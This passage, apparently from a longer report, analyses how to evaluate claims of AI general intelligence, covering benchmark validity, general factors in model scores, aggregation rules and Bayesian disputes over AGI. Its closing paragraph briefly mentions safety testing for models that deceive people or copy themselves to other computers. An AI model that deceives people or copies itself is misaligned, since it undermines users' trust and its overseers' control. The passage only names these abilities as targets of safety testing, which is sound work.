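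A result for one kind of task may not hold for another, even when both are called employment law. The product's drafts were only somewhat worse for notice periods than for dismissal clauses. But human review reduced the defective memos from 38 to 1 for dismissal clauses and only from 52 to 18 for notice periods, so no single figure for the effect of review would have predicted both results.

The firm now has good evidence for one use, but this doesn't confirm that the developer's benchmark predicts the quality of legal work. To test that, the firm would have to check across several systems whether higher benchmark scores went with fewer defects. In Reynolds's terms, the firm's own test replaces the inference from the benchmark. The firm can reasonably use the product for dismissal clauses without deciding whether the model is good at legal reasoning, let alone generally intelligent.

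Something like the faulty inference has happened in practice. Reynolds cites research by Magesh and colleagues on legal search products that sellers had advertised as free of invented material because they drew on reliable databases. When the researchers tested two of the leading products, each gave false or unsupported information on more than 17 per cent of queries.

### Whether this adds anything to Kane

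This may already be familiar to specialists in educational testing. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats the use of a score as an argument and asks testers to set out every inference and assumption between the answers and the conclusion. A complete argument would include the assumption that each inference starts from what the previous one established, so Kane's method already requires evidence for that assumption.

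Reynolds agrees and doesn't claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory, but replies that Kane's advice to look for the weakest link in a chain assumes that the links form a chain. With AI, a developer may test the model, a university the product and a customer the review procedure, and someone else may combine their results later. Nobody designed the studies to fit together, so someone has to check whether they do before looking for the weakest link.

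This is a fair answer, and it makes the contribution practical. Its value depends on whether people who compare the five fields make fewer mistakes than people who simply read the studies carefully. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has tested this yet.

### A form to complete before testing

Reynolds suggests recording the intended projection before looking at the final results. A completed form doesn't make a claim true, and an evaluator could still narrow a failing claim until it passed. That is harder to do unnoticed if the form has a date and other people can see it. This shorter version has entries for the claim about Larch:

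| Field | In the test | In the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Larch 2.1 with a web browser and a code editor | The same |
| Population | 200 tasks drawn at random from a list of 4,000 | All non-physical tasks that adults in Britain do at work, in education and at home |
| Conditions | No human help, at most £50 a task, clear written instructions | No human help, at most £50 a task, instructions as people normally give them |
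| Outcome | Two markers judge the work at least as good and as fast as a skilled median adult's | The same |
| Period | 1 to 14 March | Until Larch or its tools change |

- **Unit of sampling:** one task, which counts once however many times Larch attempts it.
- **Differences that could matter:** the list may leave out common tasks, and real instructions are often vague.
- **Tests of those differences:** set 100 further tasks from diaries kept by people who had no part in writing the list, and use the diarists' own wording. Report the results separately.
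- **Rule for the 200 tasks:** 188 or more successes support a success rate of at least 90 per cent on the list, 172 or fewer defeat it, and anything between leaves it unresolved. (These limits come from one-sided 95 per cent bounds. Larch's 183 would be unresolved.)
- **Who can supply the evidence:** the developer for the exact version and settings, and the tester for the tasks, the markers and the human comparison.
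- **What reopens the claim:** a new version of Larch, a different browser or editor, or a new cost limit.

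## Checking whether many scores reflect one general ability

The claim about Larch concerns finished tasks, so a tester can check it without deciding what ability produced the successes. Many published claims are about the ability itself. A company that says its model leads a "reasoning benchmark" treats the score as a measure of reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

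A claim of general intelligence may include the stronger claim that scores on many different tests all come from one general ability. To judge that, people first need some idea of what a single score means.

### Three accounts of a reasoning score

Suppose Larch gets 90 per cent on a benchmark of 500 puzzles. Some involve finding the next number in a sequence (such as 21 after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), and others involve drawing a conclusion from two premises or making a plan with several steps. The makers call the score a measure of reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what would justify that claim.

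The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of predicted relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. For reasoning, the predictions might be that systems with high scores on the puzzles also do well on other reasoning tests and on tests of working memory, but are no better or worse than others at emotional intelligence. The makers would test many systems to see whether the scores fit these predictions.

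Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Suppose a bank wants to use the puzzle scores to choose a system for assessing loan applications. It would need evidence that the marking is correct, that the 500 puzzles represent the wider range of such puzzles, and that success at them predicts sound loan decisions. Larch's score of 90 per cent could be a good reason to use it to check a puzzle magazine but a poor reason to use it to assess loans. Messick would also consider the consequences of choosing systems this way.

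Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the most demanding. It requires that reasoning ability exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. The makers would have to find something inside Larch that deserves to be called reasoning ability and show that changing it changes the score. The experiment with Sam's bag of popcorn would provide evidence of this kind, but only for a single belief.

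The same evidence can support a test under one of these accounts but not another. Suppose the puzzles mostly reward a large vocabulary, and systems with large vocabularies also happen to have good working memories. The scores would then correlate with working memory, as the network predicts. Borsboom would still reject them, because vocabulary is causing the differences in scores. The bank might accept them as long as high scorers made good decisions about loans.

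### A network borrowed from human psychology

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. Borsboom's account requires more than anyone can currently show, since researchers have found mechanisms inside language models for narrow tasks such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but not for reasoning as a whole. Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion drawn from a score, but offer little help in defining reasoning. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network.

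Reynolds replies that Kane's method was never meant to define reasoning, and that even excellent evidence that a model can reason wouldn't show that lawyers will catch its mistakes. The two positions seem compatible, because claiming that Larch can reason requires an account of reasoning, while the bank may need only a good record on loans. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) therefore asks evaluators to decide at the start whether their claim is about a construct or about a criterion, such as the share of loans that customers repay.

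The weak point in Freiesleben's proposal is the source of its network. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is also the basis of the ten-domain battery in *A Definition of AGI*. The theory is about people, and nobody has shown that abilities are related in the same way in machines. Freiesleben admits that applying it to machines is a substantial assumption, and defends it by arguing that people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect whatever usually comes with reasoning in a person. Testing a model against a human network can at least show when that expectation is wrong.

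That is a good reason to start with the human theory. But Freiesleben also thinks that when scores conflict with the theory, researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first. This is risky with a theory developed for humans, because the conflict may be the best available evidence that the theory doesn't fit machines. The opposite mistake is to revise the network after every unexpected result until it could fit any scores. Researchers could guard against both mistakes by writing down the predicted relations in advance and testing any revised network on models that weren't used to revise it.

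### What benchmark makers report

Few benchmark makers do anything this elaborate. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The makers of 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only about two-fifths of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.

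Just over half of the articles (53.4 per cent) gave any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4 per cent included a human baseline. These figures describe what authors reported, so some benchmarks without evidence of validity may still be good measures that nobody has checked.

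Bean and colleagues give an example of how a sensible-looking choice can spoil a measure. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Scores on a benchmark made from its questions would not predict how well a model calculates with large, awkward numbers, which language models have often done badly.

### Scores that rise together

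In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found the same pattern many times since, and they call it the positive manifold. They use a correlation coefficient, $r$, to measure how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls perfectly in line as the other rises. Across a wide range of human tests, the average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

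Spearman's explanation was a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation that the tests share. A related and simpler statistic is the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as one number can. If there are $p$ tests and every pair correlates at the same positive $r$, its share of all the variation is

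$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

If each of the $p$ tests is scaled to have variance 1, their total variance is $p$. The best single summary then weights all the tests equally, and its variance is $1+(p-1)r$.

| Correlation between every pair of tests | First component, 4 tests | First component, 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.52 | 64% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 91% |

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely their scores agree. With four unrelated tests it is still 25 per cent, so a share of 64 per cent does not mean that ability is 64 per cent general. A share from four tests is also not directly comparable with one from twelve.

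A strong general factor doesn't prove that a single ability causes it, even in people. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small abilities and the selections overlapped. If each test used 50 out of 100 unrelated skills, chosen at random, any two tests would share about 25 skills on average. Their scores would correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the figure for people, and would show a general factor even though none of the skills was a general ability.

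### A general factor in 591 language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in machines, treating each model as a test-taker. They started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent for people.

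This doesn't mean that the models were more generally intelligent than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were unusually reliable, partly because many had hundreds of questions, and that unreliable tests correlate less. Their tests were also more alike than those in a good battery for people, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They had expected four separate abilities beneath the general factor, but that structure didn't fit the data, and they found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

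Researchers who found a general factor in language models' test scores call it "artificial general ability". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models learnt from their training. The statistics look the same in both cases, because a pupil who has had good lessons in every subject will also do well in every examination.

### The fall from 92 to 64 per cent

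In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor has changed as models have developed. The main comparison divides the models by release date and uses four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release date | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
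| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models introduced a second dimension because they were further ahead on hard problems than on everything else.

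The 64 per cent figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, random scores for four models would give a first component that explains about 60 per cent of the variance on average. Krakauer says the usual significance test can't be applied to this group and calls the second dimension suggestive.

The evidence is somewhat stronger in a version that adds a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Both figures are far above what shuffled scores would produce, but Krakauer didn't test whether the fall could be due to chance. It also happened before the reasoning models arrived, so they can't explain it.

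Saturation could also have contributed. When a benchmark is saturated, the order of the leading models depends on small chance differences, so the benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks fall even if the models' abilities are still as closely linked as before.

When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component on the four benchmarks always explained at least 90 per cent of the variance. Much of that strength arises because later models were better at everything than early ones. On the five benchmarks, removing the trend over time reduced the pooled figure from 90 to 77 per cent. A general factor therefore remains among models of similar age, but it is weaker than it appears in the pooled data.

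Krakauer's conclusion that models gain some abilities at the expense of others is also doubtful. It rests on a negative correlation, −0.24 on average, among the scores that remained after removing the first component from the five benchmarks. Removing that component here amounts to subtracting each model's own average, so the remaining scores must add up to roughly zero for each model. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off.

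### Paid work, reasoning and knowledge

Larger studies from August and September 2026 also found that one dimension dominates, but their results don't support a simple interpretation of it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July for 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, and Zhu asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that the academic ones don't. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12.

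The first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models' scores on that factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, which suggests that the benchmarks reflect one capability.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and a prediction from three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance, which suggests that a single number can't capture everything the benchmarks measure. The improvement disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic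 benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that paid work needs a special ability.

The 77 per cent may be the most useful figure for someone choosing between models. A model's standing on a varied set of tests is a good guide to its standing on another, broadly similar test. However, all these benchmarks run on a computer and have a scoring rule, and the results predict how a model will compare with others, not whether it can do the work.

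Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They checked whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models similarly and whether benchmarks of different concepts agree less, as Cronbach and Meehl's account requires. The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks met the first requirement but not the second. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on another reasoning benchmark.

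Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), using the same scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor of similar model rankings as testing the same concept. Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabelled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may be reasoning badly, and model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score are closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other tests of bias.

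Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general dimension before comparing concepts. This limits what their result shows about reasoning and knowledge. If we gave children aged four to fourteen a vocabulary test and a running race, the two rankings would agree quite well, because older children do better at both. That agreement wouldn't show that vocabulary and running are the same ability. To tell them apart, we would compare children of the same age.

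### Size, training data and shared ancestry

Differences in size may make language models' scores on different tests correlate, as differences in age do for children. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's rank on the general factor correlated at 0.62 with its rank by number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) removed the expected effect of size from each score. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

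Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty was so large that the true change could be zero. A later release date can reflect many things, including more training data, better methods and more practice on popular kinds of benchmark. A larger collection of text is likely to contain more law, chemistry and computer code, so a model trained on it could improve in each without any ability common to all three.

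Even if model size or training data explains the factor, it could still reflect a general ability, because training a larger model on more text might produce one. The larger model might instead learn a greater number of separate skills, as in Thomson's example. Correlations between models can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could learn more by training one model further on chemistry alone and testing whether it also gets better at unfamiliar problems in law.

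Many models are modified copies of others, so scores from 20 models may provide much less evidence than scores from 20 independently developed ones. Suppose ten are close variants of one original and ten are close variants of another. If the first original is better at both law and coding, scores on the two tests will correlate almost perfectly across all 20 models, even though this is effectively a comparison of two models on two tests.

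Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing models' names, and found similar results with stricter and looser rules. But models with different names can have a common ancestor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method for detecting this from outputs alone. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the model's variant of that gene, then calculates the genetic distance between models. A researcher could use these distances to group related models and count each family once.

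### A general factor without a general model

A general factor describes differences between models, so even one that survived all these checks would not show that any model is general. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 per cent on a test of law, and each gets the same score on tests of coding and cookery. Every correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variation, yet all three models do badly in every subject. Suppose three other models score between 97 and 99 per cent on every test, in no consistent order. Their scores have no general factor, yet all three models are excellent in every subject.

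Krakauer gives each model a general score from 0 to 100. The 2024 model o1-preview scores 100 because it was the best of the 19 models compared. Adding a better model would lower o1-preview's score, even though its abilities would be the same.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "general". Ilić and Gignac cite a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to use "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among scores on different tests. Most people who announce AGI mean that a particular system has reached a high level across many kinds of task. Because a positive manifold could exist among very weak systems, even overwhelming evidence for one doesn't show that any system has reached that level.

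A general factor also covers only the abilities that the tests measure. If no test requires a model to remember what happened last week, a model that can't do so may still rank first.

### Putting scores on one scale

To judge a particular system's level, a tester has to look at its scores in each domain and usually wants to combine them, but the scores may not be on comparable scales. For example, it would be meaningless to add a score of 85 per cent to an Elo rating of 1,500, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Most of the benchmarks in Zhu's study report the percentage of correct answers, but one deducts marks for invented facts and another uses Elo ratings.

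Zhu converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average model's score. This works well for studying correlations, but less well for judging whether a system is generally intelligent, because the result depends on which other models are in the group, and a poor model can score above average if the others are worse.

Percentages may not be comparable with one another either. A system that gets 80 per cent in basic arithmetic is worse than most adults, while one that gets 30 per cent on unsolved research problems is better than nearly all of them. If the claim compares the system with people, the tester can rank each score among those of people with the relevant skill, or count how many tasks the system does as well as the median person. The claim about Larch uses the second method.

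### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Once the scores are comparable, the tester has to decide whether excellent work in one domain can offset failure in another. An average allows this completely. A minimum rule, which takes the lowest domain score as the overall score, doesn't allow it at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the two with a family of means:

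$$M_q = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. When $q$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $q$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean in the limit as $q$ approaches 0, the harmonic mean when $q$ is −1, and the minimum score in the limit as $q$ approaches $-\infty$.

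Suppose Larch's 200 tasks fall into five equal groups, and its 183 successes divide among them as in the middle column below. The last column shows what would happen if Larch were almost unable to learn new skills.

| | Larch | Larch, if it could hardly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% | 100% |
| Paperwork | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Planning | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Learning new games and software | 62.5% | 5% |
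| **Average** | **91.5%** | **80%** |
| **Geometric mean** | **90.1%** | **54.4%** |
| **Harmonic mean** | **88.5%** | **20.8%** |
| **Minimum** | **62.5%** | **5%** |

Larch's average score is above 90 per cent, although it fails more than a third of the learning tasks. Its minimum score is far lower. A moderate weakness like this one barely lowers the geometric and harmonic means, but they fall steeply when a score gets close to zero.

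Fourati applies the formula to the ten domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* and averages the results for every $q$ from −1 to 1. By Fourati's figures, GPT-5's score drops from 58 to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent. GPT-5's score drops mainly because it scored zero for storing new memories. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so a system without a working memory, for example, will also reason badly, and general knowledge cannot make up for it.

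The exact figure of 24 per cent means little, however. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. With Fourati's choice, a millionth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent. With a hundredth, it would be 39 per cent. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but the scales are unrelated, so this could be a coincidence.

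Fourati rejects a pure minimum rule because the overall score would change only when the weakest domain improved. A system could double its ability in nine domains and appear to have made no progress. One badly designed test can also determine the overall score, and the rule is sensitive to chance. If a system's true success rate is 90 per cent in each of ten domains, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 87 on average.

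An average can hide a weakness in a domain that has few questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites experiments that found this effect. If only ten of Larch's 200 tasks had involved learning, it could have failed all ten and lost just 5 points.

Testers can partly determine whether a strength makes up for a weakness. A system that forgets everything may manage if it keeps good notes, much as a harness helped GPT-6 Astra by preserving its reasoning. But a system that can't hear won't be able to transcribe a phone call, however good it is at mathematics. The best check is to set tasks that need both the strong ability and the weak one, such as preparing this year's accounts with software that came out last week.

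The right rule also depends on the claim. An average suits the claim that a system can do most tasks, as long as the weights match how often people do them. The claim that a system can match people in every important kind of thinking requires a minimum score in each domain. The claim about Larch requires only 90 per cent of tasks overall, so Larch's weakness at learning doesn't refute that claim. Someone who thinks general intelligence must include learning could add a condition before the test, such as at least 80 per cent in each of the five groups. Larch would fail that condition, because it completed 25 of the 40 learning tasks, which puts its true success rate there probably between 47 and 78 per cent.

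## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Two people could accept all of Larch's results, including its poor record at learning new software, and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Tests can make a conclusion more probable, but people have to decide how probable it must be before they accept it. Researchers and philosophers disagreed in this way about real systems in 2026.

### The case that the evidence is already sufficient

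*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that current language models are generally intelligent. The four authors, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say a system need not be perfect, master every field, think as people do or surpass people, because no human is perfect or masters every field, and an alien could be intelligent without thinking like us.

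They then consider three levels of evidence, which Johnson summarises in an article for the university:

| Level | What a system has to do | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Read and write, and hold an adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Met |
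| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few humans do |

Chen and colleagues don't treat any one test as decisive. They argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. They want people to judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge one another, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

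Chen and colleagues answer several objections by pointing to people with the same supposed defect. They compare the facts that language models invent to people's false memories. To the objection that language models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year. They also say that when a system does what sceptics said it couldn't, the sceptics retreat to predicting that it will fail at something slightly harder.

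The mathematical results since February bear on the third level. The first open problems that AI systems solved were mostly obscure. According to a paper quoted in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems the paper covered. By December, AI systems had solved problems that experts had worked on for decades. This meets the third level in mathematics, or comes very close, but adds little evidence of breadth.

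### Equal standards for people and machines

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, objects that how something came about should affect what we infer from it. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks we are in that position with AI, because large teams of engineers built these systems to produce this kind of output.

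Invented numbers can illustrate how much this objection matters. Suppose that a person or language model with real medical competence passes a written examination with probability 0.9. A person without it passes with probability 0.02, and a model without it passes with probability 0.3 because it has trained on thousands of similar questions. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 45 for a person and 3 for a model. Starting from even odds, the person's competence becomes 98 per cent probable and the model's only 75 per cent. The model would need four independent passes to provide at least as much evidence as the person's single pass.

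Holding machines and people to "the same standard" can therefore mean giving them the same tests or requiring the same final probability that they have general intelligence. Maudlin's argument is a good reason to prefer the second. Much of what Chen and colleagues want is compatible with this, since they can still insist that nobody demand 99 per cent for a machine and 90 per cent for a person. However, they can't assume that an olympiad medal is equally strong evidence for both.

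Maudlin goes further, saying that no output could be enough on its own, since a lookup table could produce it. That doesn't follow from the fruit example. A suspicious shopper can cut the apple open, taste it and plant the seeds, and after enough checks it hardly matters who was selling it. Maudlin also believes that intelligence involves producing answers in a way suitably similar to ours. If that is part of the definition, behaviour is at best indirect evidence, and the dispute with Chen and colleagues is largely about what "intelligence" means.

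A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion complains that the comparison is too generous to machines, which have far more memory, data and energy than any person. The contributor likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight, and suggests comparing a human with a machine that needs the same energy and space. This would be a sensible test of efficiency, but an employer who wants accurate tax returns has no reason to care how much the system had to read. Someone who shares Chollet's definition does have a reason to care, and would not accept the answer about the slow chess master.

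### Whether a known mechanism is explanation enough

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat both people and language models as black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we have no explanation of what people do other than intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour well enough without intelligence, so to establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for what a system does.

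No machine could pass this test, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but a real AGI would also fail if its makers understood how it worked. People would fail too if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works. An explanation in terms of circuits doesn't rule out one in terms of abilities. For example, we can explain a chess computer's move by the currents in its chips and also by the threat to its king.

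Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing what it learnt. *Against LLM reductionism* points out that larger models can do tasks their predecessors couldn't, with essentially the same architecture and training process. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's objection still supports a point close to Maudlin's, that a model's training makes some rival explanations more likely and testers should take this into account.

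The scientists Quattrociocchi and Capraro and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote the other reply in *Nature*. They argue in a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as human evaluators did. But when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident.

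Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone provides "no insight" into whether a system has the processes that general intelligence needs. The study of news sources doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, namely how confident the models were and what reasons they gave. This supports using better behavioural tests, such as ones that reward a system for admitting that it can't tell.

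Some of their evidence is also out of date. They discounted AI's mathematical results because the problems were obscure, and they cited studies in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. However, they said that general intelligence requires reliability in unfamiliar conditions, and a system that still fails nearly three in five of the index's freelance projects has not shown such reliability.

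### A definition that changes between objections

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do. Critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, which a language model doesn't have. Chen and colleagues reply that this is "anthropocentric bias", since we would call a disembodied alien intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability didn't reduce his intelligence. In another comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds their reply puzzling, because the definition was about humans, so the alien might be intelligent and still not meet it.

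The complaint is justified, but easy to deal with. Chen and colleagues could limit their definition to non-physical tasks, as the claim about Larch does, or say that "almost all" allows a few failures at physical ones. They would then have to keep to that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with several stricter definitions.

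Agency, the capacity to form and pursue goals, is harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence doesn't require it, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that a *generally* intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when it meets a new situation. A contributor to Leiter Reports explains that nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar situation, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If a person always decides that for the system, some of the general intelligence belongs to the person.

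Another contributor answers that developers limit their products' independence for safety, and that researchers have built agents that set their own goals. Testers can examine part of the ability to set goals. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell players how to win, and GPT-6 Astra nearly always works it out. But each game has a definite goal to discover, so players don't have to choose one, as someone who takes over a failing shop does when deciding whether to save it or close it.

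### What each side would have to show

Chen and colleagues would need to choose one definition of general intelligence and apply it to every objection. They would need results from one system, in one configuration, across a wide sample of the tasks that definition covers. Olympiad medals and fluent conversation leave out most of what people do at work. Chen and colleagues would also have to show that a system without general intelligence would be unlikely to get the same results.

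Sceptics would need to give a rival explanation that predicts failure on tasks nobody has yet tried. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, comes close when he argues that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes rely on views about economic or social policy that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions never learns about them. If this is right, models should do worse than experienced lawyers at predicting decisions in which such views matter. A contributor objects that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Testers could check by telling the model about the judges' unwritten reasons and seeing whether it then does as well as the lawyers.

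The same contributor asked what would convince the sceptics that an AI system was intelligent. One reply was that many might drop much of their resistance if a machine reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. No human can meet that standard, but it is a definite one. Anyone who thinks no behaviour could ever be enough should say so at the start, because further tests would waste both sides' time.

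### Different starting points

People who agree on what a test shows can still reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. Suppose two people each want to be more than 95 per cent sure, and the passes are independent, each with a Bayes factor of 3.

| Independent passes | Probability, starting from 0.5 | Probability, starting from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
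| 1 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

The first person is convinced after three passes and the second after six. In between, each may think the other unreasonable, though both are following Bayes' rule correctly. The number of passes needed is the smallest whole number $n$ for which

$$n > \frac{\ln(\text{target odds} / \text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{Bayes factor})}$$

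Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and the target odds for 95 per cent are 19 to 1. Even someone who started at one in a thousand would need only nine passes.

Disagreement about the Bayes factor can matter more. Suppose a third person also starts at 0.5 but thinks that a system without general intelligence would pass each test with probability 0.75, compared with 0.9 for a system that has it. Each pass then has a Bayes factor of only 1.2, and this person needs 17 passes. Much of the dispute between Chen and colleagues and their critics seems to be about how easily a system could do well at examinations and conversation without being generally intelligent.

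All these figures assume independent passes, which are rare in practice. Most tests of language models are written tasks with checkable answers, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. Whatever explains success on one test may therefore explain success on most of the others. The tests may also share a harness, and companies are more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

If one in ten of the systems without general intelligence would pass every test in a series, the combined Bayes factor can't exceed 10. This limits how high the probability can go, as in the earlier example of shared training material. The person who started at 0.5 can't get above 0.91, and the one who started at 0.05 can't get above 0.34. To bring the second person past 0.95, the tests would have to be varied enough that fewer than one in 361 systems without general intelligence would pass them all.

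### The costs of being wrong

Whether the 95 per cent in these examples is a good choice depends on what people will do with the answer. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes two groups with opposite worries. Safety testers want to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers, before a company releases it. Other researchers worry that people are too quick to see minds in machines, as when some became attached even to ELIZA. These researchers warn that false alarms could hold back useful tools and distract people from harms that AI already causes.

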